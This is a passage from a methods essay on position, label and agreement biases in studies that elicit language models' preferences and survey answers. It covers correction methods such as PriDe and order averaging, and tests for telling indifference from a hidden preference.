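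They suspected that small models favour "A" because it so often begins an English sentence. To check, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and the small models switched to favouring "I". With less familiar labels (R, S, N, L and so on), label bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew substantially. Models seem to choose by position when no letter stands out. The two biases are evidently not independent, so a researcher cannot measure each one once and subtract it.

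Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about label bias with a different method. They gave 20 models knowledge questions and measured how often each model chose the right answer when that answer was placed under each letter. The standard deviation of these rates across letters is zero for a model with no bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo on a general knowledge test, it was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, which removes any advantage of position, barely changed it (5.1). Removing the letters, so that the model had to write out its chosen option, reduced it to 1.0. Several other models kept a pronounced bias without letters, and for two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on some tests.

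Both manipulations have side effects. A list that runs B, D, A, C looks strange, and GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9% when Zheng and colleagues used such lists. Removing the letters also changes the task, because the model writes a phrase instead of a single character, and this might partly explain the drop from 5.5 to 1.0.

A study that needs letters can still show how they affect its results. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) presents each pair of answers under two assignments of letters and matches each chosen letter to the answer it stood for before pooling the results. It also keeps the results for each assignment, so a reader can see label effects that pooling would hide.

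### PriDe

Averaging over orders multiplies the cost of a study by the number of orders. Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two factors, rescaled to add up to one:

P(letter | order) ∝ prior(letter) × content(option under that letter)

The prior is the model's pull towards the letter before content enters. Suppose the researcher takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and averages over all rotations. Every option has stood under every letter once, so the content part of the average is the same for each letter and cancels out when the result is rescaled:

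prior(letter) ∝ exp(average over orders of log P(letter | order))

Dividing the observed probability of each letter by its prior, and rescaling, leaves the content factor.

In an invented example, the prior is 0.8 for "A" and 0.2 for "B", and the content factor is 0.6 for x and 0.4 for y. With x under "A", the products are 0.48 for "A" and 0.08 for "B", so the model gives "A" a probability of 0.857. With x under "B", the products are 0.32 for "A" and 0.12 for "B", so "A" gets 0.727. The researcher sees only these two probabilities, and the logarithmic average recovers the 4-to-1 prior from them. Dividing the probabilities from the first order by this prior gives 0.857 / 0.8 for x and 0.143 / 0.2 for y, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4.

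The plain average over both orders would have been (0.857 + 0.273) / 2, or 0.565. This average falls further below x's content factor of 0.6 as the letter bias grows. If the prior for "A" were 0.99, it would be 0.504, with the content factor unchanged. PriDe in effect averages log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which the utility model's score differences predict, and a large letter bias doesn't shrink that average towards zero. Zheng and colleagues note that the plain average greatly flattens a model's answers.

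PriDe needs fewer queries than full rotation because it estimates the prior on a small sample. For 1,000 questions with four options, full rotation takes 4,000 queries. With PriDe, the researcher rotates the options in 50 questions, averages the priors from those questions, and asks the other 950 once, which takes 1,150 queries. In the tests with 20 models, PriDe removed more bias than rotation did with the same small number of queries.

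The method has several limits for preference studies. The prior mixes label and position bias, because each letter stays in the same position. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the prior is roughly the same for all questions. They found that it carried over reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, and they recommend re-estimating it in that case. Their questions had right answers, so they could check whether the correction helped, but researchers can't check this way with questions about values.

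PriDe also needs token probabilities. GPT-3.5-turbo did not provide them, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt instead. Sampling works badly when the letter bias is strong. In the example with a prior of 0.99, y has a probability of only 0.7% when x comes first, so there is an even chance that 100 samples will not contain it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return text.

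Even with exact probabilities, PriDe can make very little evidence look like a preference. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.990 when it labels x and 0.985 when it labels y. The corrected share for x is then 55%. That might reflect a slight preference, or some quirk of the prompt might have moved the probability by half a percentage point. A researcher should report the uncorrected position effect, here close to 0.49, next to the corrected share.

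### How near-random answers came to look like opinions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show what can happen when a field skips these checks. Earlier researchers had given language models opinion polls, read the first-token probabilities and compared them with the answers of different social groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to people who were moderate, had lower incomes, and were Protestant or Roman Catholic, and far from widowed people and those aged 65 or over. The training text was a natural place to look for the reason.

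Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the same method to put their 25 census questions to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people in the 2019 data. They first kept the census order of the options. The entropy of a model's answers rose with its size but hardly changed from question to question, whereas in the census it varied greatly. All of the models had a substantial A-bias, and those with up to a few billion parameters almost always answered "A", so the rise in entropy does not necessarily mean that larger models represent a more diverse population.

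When the researchers averaged each model's answers over the orders of the options (up to 5,000 per question, or 50 for OpenAI's models), the effect of model size disappeared, and the only remaining pattern was that base models gave near-uniform answers. For the smallest models, this follows mathematically, because always choosing the same letter gives each of the k options an average share of 1/k. The larger base models favoured "A" less strongly, but their answers depended little on content once that bias was averaged out.

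Models with further training to follow instructions did vary more between questions, though not generally in the direction of the census. The researchers measured the distance between two answer distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(R ‖ C) = Σ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ / cᵢ)

where rᵢ is the model's share for option i and cᵢ the population's. It is zero when the distributions are identical. GPT-4 came closest to the census, yet its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

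Over a whole survey, a respondent that answers at random will appear to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 55/45 on a question and another splits 90/10, a 50/50 answer has a divergence of 0.007 bits from the first group and 0.74 bits from the second, so the random respondent seems to share the first group's opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern for every model in the census data, and again in about 1,500 American opinion questions and about 2,300 international ones. In the American polls, moderates, lower-income people, Protestants and Catholics gave the answers closest to uniform within their demographic categories, while widowed people and those over 65 gave the answers furthest from it. The earlier ranking reflected how evenly each group was divided, and random answers would have produced much the same ranking.

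Santurkar and colleagues also reported that training on human feedback moved models' answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label biases may also have produced this shift.

The study is limited by its reliance on first-token scoring, which later work found to disagree with what models write. The census questions also ask about "this person" without describing anyone, so it isn't obvious that a model should reproduce the national distribution. The researchers got similar results when they tried eight other prompts on the open models, including one that asked for an answer as a member of an American household. But the newest systems in the study are GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the results don't show that current models answer the census at random. The study's control remains useful, because any study that ranks groups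 by their closeness to a model can run the same ranking with uniform answers and see whether the order changes.

### Comparison with human response biases

People's answers also depend on the order and wording of questions, so a model that imitates people well might show the same effects. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with nine models and 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Each pair had an original and a modified version of a question, and every model answered both versions 50 times. Some modifications are known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options, rewording a question to invite agreement, or removing the middle of a scale. Others were typing errors and scrambled letters, which people ignore.

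No model showed the human pattern throughout. When the researchers reversed the options, the three base models favoured those near the top, as people do. Four of the six models with further training shifted the opposite way, and the other two showed no significant change. When the wording invited agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that…"), six models agreed significantly more often, one agreed less, and two did not change.

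The typing errors are the most useful part of the design because they should not change the answers, which makes the effect of a reversal or rewording easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers moved by 5.5 on the paper's scale when the wording invited agreement, but by 12 to 29 in the other direction when the words contained errors. The first shift is statistically significant, but there is little reason to call it a human-like tendency to agree when the model is this sensitive to misspellings. For Solar, a Llama 2 model trained on instructions, the invitation to agree moved the answers by 18.5 and none of the errors had a significant effect, so the wording itself seems to have mattered.

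### Order effects in recent models

Results from 2025 and 2026 range from no measurable order effect to complete dependence on order, and small models still do worst. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers prices from choices, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker preference for it, and GPT-4o had little or none. *QSTN* (2025) describes an experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues in which all nine models chose an option more often when it was at the end of the list than when it was at the beginning. The difference was more than twentyfold for Llama 3.1 8B and smaller for the larger models.

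Large models can also favour a position. In April 2026, @LechMazur (2026) published a benchmark in which models judge two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median model flipped on 45% of the decisive pairs, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, and GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%. By the formula for the flip rate, independent draws without a position effect can't produce a rate above 50%, so GPT-5.4's flips must have come at least partly from a position effect, with a typical size (the root mean square of d) of at least 0.28.

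*Maya a1* (2026) reports far lower rates for gemma4-31b, which classified texts under every rotation of three or five labels. The model changed its answer on 0.9% of sentiment items, 2.4% of hardware items and none of the 58 support tickets. Those items had clear right answers, and the model's accuracy was above 96%. A choice between two light edits of one story is much less clear-cut, so a low order effect in a classification task doesn't prove that a model will be steady in a preference study.

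The direction of a model's order bias can change with the question format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini. That model leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in an open format, but towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points on yes/no questions and 12.9 points under forced choice. Correcting the open-format answers with the bias measured in either of the other formats would have increased the error.

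How a researcher accesses the model can also affect how often its answers are fixed on a letter. In Won and colleagues' tests of Opus 4.8, the share of dilemmas with a fixed letter was 0.61 through Anthropic's subscription client, 0.39 through the plain API, and 0.22 with reasoning switched on. Only the client changed between the first two. A position effect therefore describes a model in a particular configuration, and a study should measure it in the configuration it uses for its main results.

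### Rating scales

Researchers can also reverse the order of a rating scale. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) keeps the numbers in place and reverses their meanings, so that 1 takes the label that 5 had. The researcher then converts the ratings on the reversed scale back by subtracting each from 6.

On a five-point scale, a model that always answers "2" gets a 2 in the original order and a 4 in the reversed order, once that answer is converted back to the original scale. The average is 3, the midpoint, just as a fixed letter averages to 50%. Half the difference between the two ratings (original minus converted) is −1, which reveals the fixed answer. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), where the small model Phi-3-mini simulated survey respondents, reversing the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 0.8 points on a five-point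 scale.

A model could also fail this test because it ignores the new labels and keeps treating 5 as "most". Ratings of several items will distinguish this from a fixed number, because a model that ignores the labels still gives different numbers to important and trivial items.

Reversal cannot detect a constant "3", because the midpoint converts to itself and the two ratings agree perfectly. The researcher needs items with an obvious answer instead. If the model rates both "Parents should feed their children" and "Parents should let their children starve" at 3, its rating of a contested statement at 3 is very weak evidence of a neutral view. Removing the middle option is less informative, because the model must then choose another answer, which may reflect another habit.

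### Agreement and yes–no questions

Where the answer is "agree" or "yes", the researcher can reverse the statement instead of the options. Let p be the rate at which a model agrees with a statement, and q the rate at which it agrees with the opposite statement. Disagreeing with the opposite counts as support for the original, so substituting a = p and b = 1 − q in the formulas for the two-order test gives

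support for the statement: (p + 1 − q) / 2

agreement effect: (p + q − 1) / 2

Always agreeing gives a support of 0.5 and an agreement effect of 0.5. Always answering "no" gives the same support but an agreement effect of −0.5.

Dorner, Sühr and colleagues applied this idea to personality tests in *Do personality tests generalize to large language models?* (2023). The models often agreed with both an item and its reverse, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". The usual scoring would place such a model in the middle of the scale. Reversed statements would also help interpret the Political Compass results of Röttger and colleagues, whose models sometimes agreed with a proposition in multiple choice but argued against it in free text. If a model had also agreed with the opposite proposition, that would have shown that the multiple-choice format caused the agreement.

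On moral questions, the bias may instead be towards "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no", so their advice changed with the phrasing of the question. The human participants had no such bias. The models also favoured inaction more than people did, and researchers can separate these two tendencies only by also asking the reversed question. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a man should report a colleague's theft, and the researcher then asks whether he should keep quiet about it. A second "no" suggests a bias towards "no", while a "yes" shows a consistent preference for not reporting. A study that used only the first question would record opposition to reporting in either case.

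Writing a true opposite is harder than it looks. Someone can reject both "The government spends too much on defence" and "The government spends too little on defence", because spending may be about right. The pair then yields a negative agreement effect without any bias. Adding "not" to the statement avoids this gap, but a weak model may overlook the word and answer both versions alike. A few factual pairs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", will show whether the model handles the negation. (Agreement among simulated respondents has further complications, since real groups of people differ in how readily they agree.)

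### Rows of identical ratings

Two simple indices from research on careless survey respondents, who click through a questionnaire without reading it, are easy to apply to a series of ratings from a model. One is the longest run of identical answers. The other is within-person variability, the standard deviation of one person's answers across items.

The table below gives invented answers to ten statements about sociability, on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The odd-numbered statements describe a sociable person and the even-numbered ones a withdrawn person. The last column gives the standard deviation recalculated after subtracting the answers to the even-numbered statements from 6. This recoding makes a high number always mean sociable.

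| Respondent | Answers | Longest run | Standard deviation | Standard deviation after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 10 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Alternating | 3 4 3 4 3 4 3 4 3 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sociable | 4 2 5 1 4 2 4 1 5 2 | 1 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Random | 5 1 3 3 2 5 4 1 2 4 | 2 | 1.49 | 1.48 |

The constant respondent's mean is 4, and every deviation is zero. The sociable respondent's mean is 3, and the squared deviations add up to 22, so the standard deviation is √(22/9), or 1.56. If all five numbers were equally likely, ten identical answers would arise by chance about once in two million rows, so the constant respondent's row is clearly not random.

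Neither index is enough alone. The alternating respondent has the shortest possible run, although its answers barely vary. The random respondent looks as normal as the sociable one on both indices. Recoding separates these two because the sociable respondent's answers, which all express the same trait, move closer together, while the random answers stay as scattered as before. The constant row becomes more variable after recoding because it records agreement with contrary statements.

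The longest run of identical answers is harder to interpret for a language model than for a person, who answers the questions one after another and gets bored. Researchers often ask a model each question in a fresh conversation, so the run depends on the order in which they stored the answers. The share of the most common answer gives similar information and doesn't depend on order. If the model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, a long run is meaningful again, but the model may be copying its own earlier answers. Asking the items separately would show whether the run still appears.

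A constant row can be legitimate. If all ten statements had described a sociable person, a very sociable respondent could sincerely answer 5 to each. A healthy person asked about ten rare diseases should answer "no" ten times, and a model asked to rate ten atrocities should probably give them all the lowest score. Because the items in each case have the same answer, the row can't show whether the respondent read them. Adding reversed items helps, because a respondent who reads the questions will answer those differently, for example by reporting a common cold or giving an act of kindness a high score. Even reversed items may not help with a row of 3s, because someone with no view on sociability could answer 3 to all of them without contradiction. The researcher then needs items that no one who read them would answer with a 3.

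## Whether an order-dependent answer expresses indifference

When a model answers "A" in both orders of a pair, its order-averaged preference is 50%, and a utility model gives the two options equal scores. Those scores are right if the model has no preference, but wrong if its bias towards "A" hides a weak one. Won and colleagues gave Claude Opus eight questions of taste, such as a choice between café names. Opus scored only 0.03 on their index of how far answers lie from an even split. They did not interpret the result, because they had not measured the position effect for those questions and so couldn't tell indifference from choosing the same letter regardless of order.

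### The argument that "A" means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair of outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per order at temperature 1, and pooled the answers. They then fitted their Thurstonian model, in which

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Larger models' pooled answers were further from 50%, and their fitted utilities better predicted answers on pairs left out of the fit. Larger models also gave fewer circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x), and the rate was below 1% for the largest. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

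Pooling the two orders hides any position effect, and Mazeika and colleagues defend the practice in Appendix G of their paper. Order effects became rarer in larger models, but even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes chose the same letter after the options were swapped. On five randomly chosen pairs where neither option clearly won, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues propose that this is a learned way to express indifference. On their account, a model with no preference still has to answer, so it picks the same letter in both orders, and averaging over the orders gives the 50/50 answer that the model couldn't give directly.

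They offer two pieces of evidence. First, across a wide range of language models, utility models fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted held-out choices much better than those fitted without averaging. Second, in one example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It took the money in both orders when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

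In this example, GPT-4o doesn't answer "A" regardless of content, since it would then have done so at $1,000 and $10,000 too. A fixed letter on one pair therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks preferences in general. But the researchers also claim that "A" expresses indifference, which they would need to support by showing that GPT-4o has no preference between the car and $3,000.

### A bias that outweighs a weak preference

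A simple formula shows how a model could produce the same answers while preferring one of the options. Let

logit P(x) = v + γs

where logit P is the log-odds of choosing x, v is the model's preference for x over y (the difference between their scores), and γ is its pull towards the first place. The term s is +1 if x comes first and −1 if it comes second. If γ is positive and larger than the size of v, the log-odds are positive when x comes first and negative when it comes second. The model then tends to pick whichever option is under "A", and at temperature zero it always does.

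The table applies the formula to the car with invented values of v and a γ of 4. The percentages are probabilities of choosing the money.

| Sum offered against the car | v | Money first | Money second | Average | Without position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −8 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $3,000, if the model is indifferent | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| $3,000, if it prefers the money | 1 | 99.3% | 4.7% | 52.0% | 73.1% |
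| $10,000 | 8 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

Both rows for $3,000 fit GPT-4o's answers. With ten runs per order, an indifferent model has a 70% chance of answering "A" all twenty times, and a model that prefers the money has a 58% chance, so twenty A's barely favour indifference. The choices at $1,000 and $10,000 don't distinguish the two explanations either, because under both, a large enough difference in value would outweigh the model's bias toward "A".

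The improvement in fit from averaging doesn't establish indifference either. A utility model without a term for position has to predict the same probability of choosing an option in either order. If the language model is indifferent, the best prediction is 50%, which is off by 48 percentage points in each order. If it prefers the money, the best prediction is 52%, which is off by 47 points. Averaging removes this error in both cases, so a better fit shows that position affected the answers, but it doesn't show what the language model would have chosen without that effect.

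If the second explanation is right, averaging shrinks weak preferences much more than strong ones in the fitted scores. A preference of 1 produces an average of 52.0%, and fitting the basic utility model to that average gives a difference of only 0.08, about a twelfth of the original. A preference of 8 produces an average of 99.1% and a fitted difference of 4.7, more than half the original.

This also affects one of the results about scale. With v fixed at 1, the order-averaged preference is 52% when γ is 4, 61% when γ is 2, and 73% when γ is 0. A series of models with identical preferences would therefore seem more decided as their position bias weakened. The low rate of circles in the largest models is harder to explain this way. If all their averaged choices were near 50%, random sampling would produce a circle in about a quarter of triples, so a rate below 1% requires many strong preferences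 that agree with one another.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* contains a real example of the shrinkage. When Llama 3.1 70B chose the same product description in both orders, it chose its own 83% of the time. But position decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions, against 26% of the others, and the model chose its own text in only 63% of all valid trials. From the 63% alone, a reader could conclude that the model had only a weak preference for its own writing. The 83% is probably too high as an overall estimate, because it excludes the items on which the preference was too weak to overcome position.

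*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that position effects cluster in choices between options of nearly equal value. Indifference could explain this clustering, but the formula also predicts it, because adding γ to the log-odds changes the choice only when v is small. The twelve models in that paper ranked investments consistently, but changing an option's position could change how strongly a model preferred it, as the formula implies.

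### Estimating the value of first place

A critic who reran some of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments suggested treating an option's position as an outcome with its own utility. The researcher would enter every outcome twice, for example as "ten people saved, shown as option A" and "ten people saved, shown as option B". The difference between the two scores could then be converted into money or lives, as the paper does with other outcomes.

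In the basic utility model, a simple version of the proposal needs only one extra parameter:

logit P(x ≻ y) = uₓ − u_y + γs

Suppose each doubling of a sum of money adds 2 to its score. If γ is 4, moving an offer from second to first place raises the log-odds of choosing it by 2γ = 8, as much as four doublings would. Against the same alternative, $3,000 in first place would be as likely to be chosen as $48,000 in second place.

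Mazeika replied by pointing to the appendix's argument about indifference and asked the critic to explain the proposal further. The critic did, but added that the argument made sense and that the proposal might not be a good idea. Another participant argued that order is just one more source of the variance that a Thurstonian model already includes. But that variance represents unpredictable variation in how a model values an outcome, whereas the researcher knows which option came first in every question and can estimate the effect of order.

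The proposal seems more useful than its author came to think. The study already has answers in both orders, and keeping them separate would prevent the shrinkage described above. It could also help show whether the model is indifferent. The scores for the car and for $3,000 depend on comparisons with many other outcomes, so the fit might predict a clear preference between them even though the model always answers "A" when comparing them directly. That would suggest that position had hidden a preference, whereas a predicted difference near zero would be consistent with indifference.

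Using a single γ assumes that position has the same effect on every question. The critic expected the favoured position to vary, and suggested entering each outcome once for the favoured position and once for the other. Choosing the favoured position from the same data would introduce bias, because even a model without position effects will pick one position slightly more often by chance. Identifying the favoured position in one set of runs and estimating its effect in another would avoid this.

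### Robust, fragile and indifferent choices

Position bias can change direction depending on the options. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found this in *Fragile Preferences* when they asked models to choose between paint colours for a child's room and between job candidates. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and chose pairs of colours that were close in appeal. The table gives the share of runs at temperature 1 in which each model chose the first of two colours, with 50 runs in each order.

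| Model | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

All four models favoured the first colour when both were attractive and the second when both were unattractive, though they switched at different levels. CVs produced a similar shift. GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate in every comparison between the best CVs and the second in every comparison between the weakest. With three colours, it chose the first 81% of the time at the ideal level, the middle 83% at the plain level, and the last 64% at the harsh level.

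These results fit poorly with the idea that an order-dependent answer is a fixed placeholder for "no preference". The models answered with the name of a colour or candidate, so they could not default to a letter. A model could still use "the first one" as a placeholder, but it's hard to see why it would switch to "the second one" for ugly colours. The shift is also a problem for the formula with a single γ, because γ would need a different value, and sometimes a different sign, at each level of quality. Yin and colleagues suggest that models judge options against an implicit standard learned in training, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle.

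To separate tie-breaking from distorted preferences, they compare the order-averaged share at two temperatures:

| Class | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | a wins in both orders | a wins more than half of all runs |
| Fragile preference for a | The same position wins in both orders | a wins more than half of all runs |
| Indifference | The same position wins in both orders | a and b win equally often |

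They illustrate the fragile class with an option a worth 5, an option b worth 5.1, and a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. At temperature zero, a wins when it comes first (5.2 against 5.1), and b wins when it comes first (5.3 against 5). Adding random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value imitates a higher temperature. With this noise, a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the runs, which reveals a preference that was not visible at temperature zero.

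At temperature zero, the three smaller models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and colour level. The researchers then tested each pair 600 times at temperature 1 and found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time, yet at temperature zero it would choose burgundy whenever burgundy came second. They also found a significant preference in five of twelve pairs of CVs. In these cases, order can lead a model to choose the option it would choose less often overall, which is what Yin and colleagues mean by an inferior option.

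Some of the eight colour results are only just significant. After correcting for twelve tests by requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 12, five colour pairs and four CV pairs remain significant. These are enough to show that a fixed position at temperature zero doesn't always mean indifference. Most of the preferences are small, as expected when researchers select options that are nearly tied.

A larger preference appears in the comparisons between men and women. At the second-highest level of CV quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate 40.6% of the time when she was a woman and 6.2% of the time when he was a man. The second candidate therefore won more often in either case, but women won 67% of the comparisons overall. Applying the formula to these shares gives a preference for women of 1.17 and a position effect of −1.55, with the minus sign indicating a pull towards second place. Without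 that pull, the formula predicts that women would win 76% of the time. At temperature zero, a single pair with these values would always go to the second candidate, and averaging would record perfect indifference. (The shares pool several professions and names, so the two estimates are only rough.)

Classifying a choice as indifferent is less well supported than classifying it as fragile. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second of two weak CVs in almost every run, even at temperature 1, and the two CVs won equally often in the 600 further runs. A complete position effect produces this even split whatever the model prefers, as the two-order algebra in the previous section implies. Yin and colleagues accept that their method can't identify the cause of an order effect when both options win equally often, and they recommend many runs at a higher temperature.

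Their statistical test can also miss a preference under a strong bias. In the invented car example, a preference of 1 gives an average of 52%. A test that treats the 600 runs as tosses of a fair coin has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so it wouldn't detect this preference. But within each order, the answers vary much less than coin tosses. Calculating the variance separately for each order gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, which would make the preference significant in the same data.

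### What happens when models can decline to choose

Models may answer "A" because they have no way to express indifference, so researchers can add options that let them do so. Mahajan and colleagues offered "Equal Preference" and "Depends" in a study comparing the values that 24 models state with the values that guide their choices in dilemmas. The study used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from an earlier framework by Chiu and colleagues. For the stated ranking, each model compared every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings. For the revealed ranking, it chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, many of which cast it as an AI system in a particular job. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, and a chess-style rating system turned these results into a ranking.

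The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They excluded neutral answers from both rankings and measured the correlation under three conditions:

| Stated values | Choices in dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
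| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Rose markedly across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Among the 16 models with a score on Epoch AI's capability index, more capable models had more closely matching rankings in the second condition (correlation 0.58, p = 0.02), but the correlations in the first and third conditions were not significant (−0.2 and −0.04).

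Models gave neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons of abstract values. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", and Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time. In the dilemmas, versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers nearly every time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly chose a side. Forced choice evidently produces many preferences that models don't express when they can answer neutrally.

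The improvement in the second condition suggests that the neutral answers carry some information. If Llama 3.1 405B had given them at random, removing them would have left a smaller, noisier sample of the same choices, and the correlation should not have risen from 0.2 to 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues infer that models give neutral answers where their preferences are weak, so the remaining choices reflect firmer priorities. This is plausible, but the extra options may also have changed the choices the models did make. Comparing forced and unforced answers to the same questions would help separate the two effects.

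The near-zero correlations in the third condition are weaker evidence. Sixteen values make 240 ordered pairs, or 1,200 questions over the five wordings. A model that answers 95% of them neutrally makes only 60 choices, an average of 7.5 per value. The researchers dropped models with more than 99% neutral answers, but a model just below that limit would make about 12 choices in the stated ranking and 30 in the dilemmas. Rankings from so few choices will correlate poorly even if the model's values are perfectly consistent. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this condition and recommend modelling neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

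They also tried to make the two rankings agree by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. A few small models improved somewhat, but many got worse, including every Claude model. One possible reason is that a strict ranking of 16 values was more definite than the model's answers supported, since the researchers removed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" answers before building it.

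### Constant "depends"

A constant "Depends" is no easier to interpret than a constant "A", because it can be either an accurate answer or a habit from training. Most questions in the abstract comparisons asked which value should "generally" or "usually" have priority, so a model could have acknowledged exceptions and still chosen one. The dilemmas described a situation, so constant neutrality is more suspicious there, although a short description can still leave out facts that matter.

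The prompts always placed the equal-preference option under "C" and "Depends" under "D", so a constant "D" could also be a label or position bias. Showing the two values in both orders can't reveal this because the neutral options never move. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that position affected how often the model chose a neutral option, "unknown", on a test of social bias with three answers. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and just over 95% of the time in the other two positions. The difference is small overall, but on 7.8% of the questions the position alone determined whether the model answered or abstained.

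As with rating scales, a researcher can detect a fixed answer by asking a question with an obvious answer, such as whether preventing a death should take priority over correcting a spelling mistake. For contested questions, the researcher can ask the model what its answer depends on, then write two versions of the situation that differ in that respect. If the model answers that privacy should yield to security only when lives are at risk, it should choose security in the version where lives are at risk and privacy in the other. If it does, its original "Depends" was honest. If it answers "Depends" to both versions, its explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the case for a fixed answer becomes much stronger.

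### Tests that could separate the readings

When a model chooses the same letter in both orders of a pair, three changes to the question would help show whether it is indifferent between the options or has a weak preference that the effect of position outweighs.

| Change to the question | Prediction if "A" signals indifference | Prediction if bias hides a weak preference |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neutral option | The model chooses it on these pairs but not on others | The model continues to favour one position |
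| Add a small bonus to one side | The model chooses the improved side in both orders | The letter stays fixed until the bonus outweighs the bias |
| Make both options identical | The model answers "A" | The model answers "A", and the strength of this pull predicts how large the bonus must be |

Testing a neutral option requires both pairs that the model decides by content and pairs that it decides by position. Adding "I have no preference between these" in each of the three possible positions would show whether the model reserves it for the pairs it decides by position. If GPT-4o switched to it for the car against $3,000 but still chose the car over $1,000, that would be real evidence of indifference. If it kept answering "A" with the neutral option available, it would be hard to argue that "A" was only a substitute for that option. The first result would be less conclusive, because a model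 with a slight preference for the money might also call the options equal.

In the bonus test, a model that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders, provided it values the extra $100. The researcher should first check that the model chooses $3,100 over $3,000, to rule out that it ignores the difference. If the model passes this check but still answers "A" in both orders when choosing between the car and $3,100, exact indifference at $3,000 can't explain the result. The model may have a bias that outweighs the bonus, or it may treat the options as only roughly comparable. Philosophers use the same test to distinguish equal value from incomparability.

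Larger bonuses can reveal a hidden preference even at temperature zero. In the invented example with a preference of 1 for the money and a position effect of 4, a bonus on the money side has to add more than 3 to its score before the model takes the money in both orders. A bonus on the car side has to add more than 5 before the model takes the car in both orders. Half the difference between these thresholds recovers the preference (1), and half their sum recovers the position effect (4). Equal thresholds would suggest that the model was indifferent to begin with. The method requires bonuses whose effects on the two scores are comparable, which the researcher would have to establish from other choices. (A full ladder of prices is a related test, with further uses for studying scenario sensitivity.)

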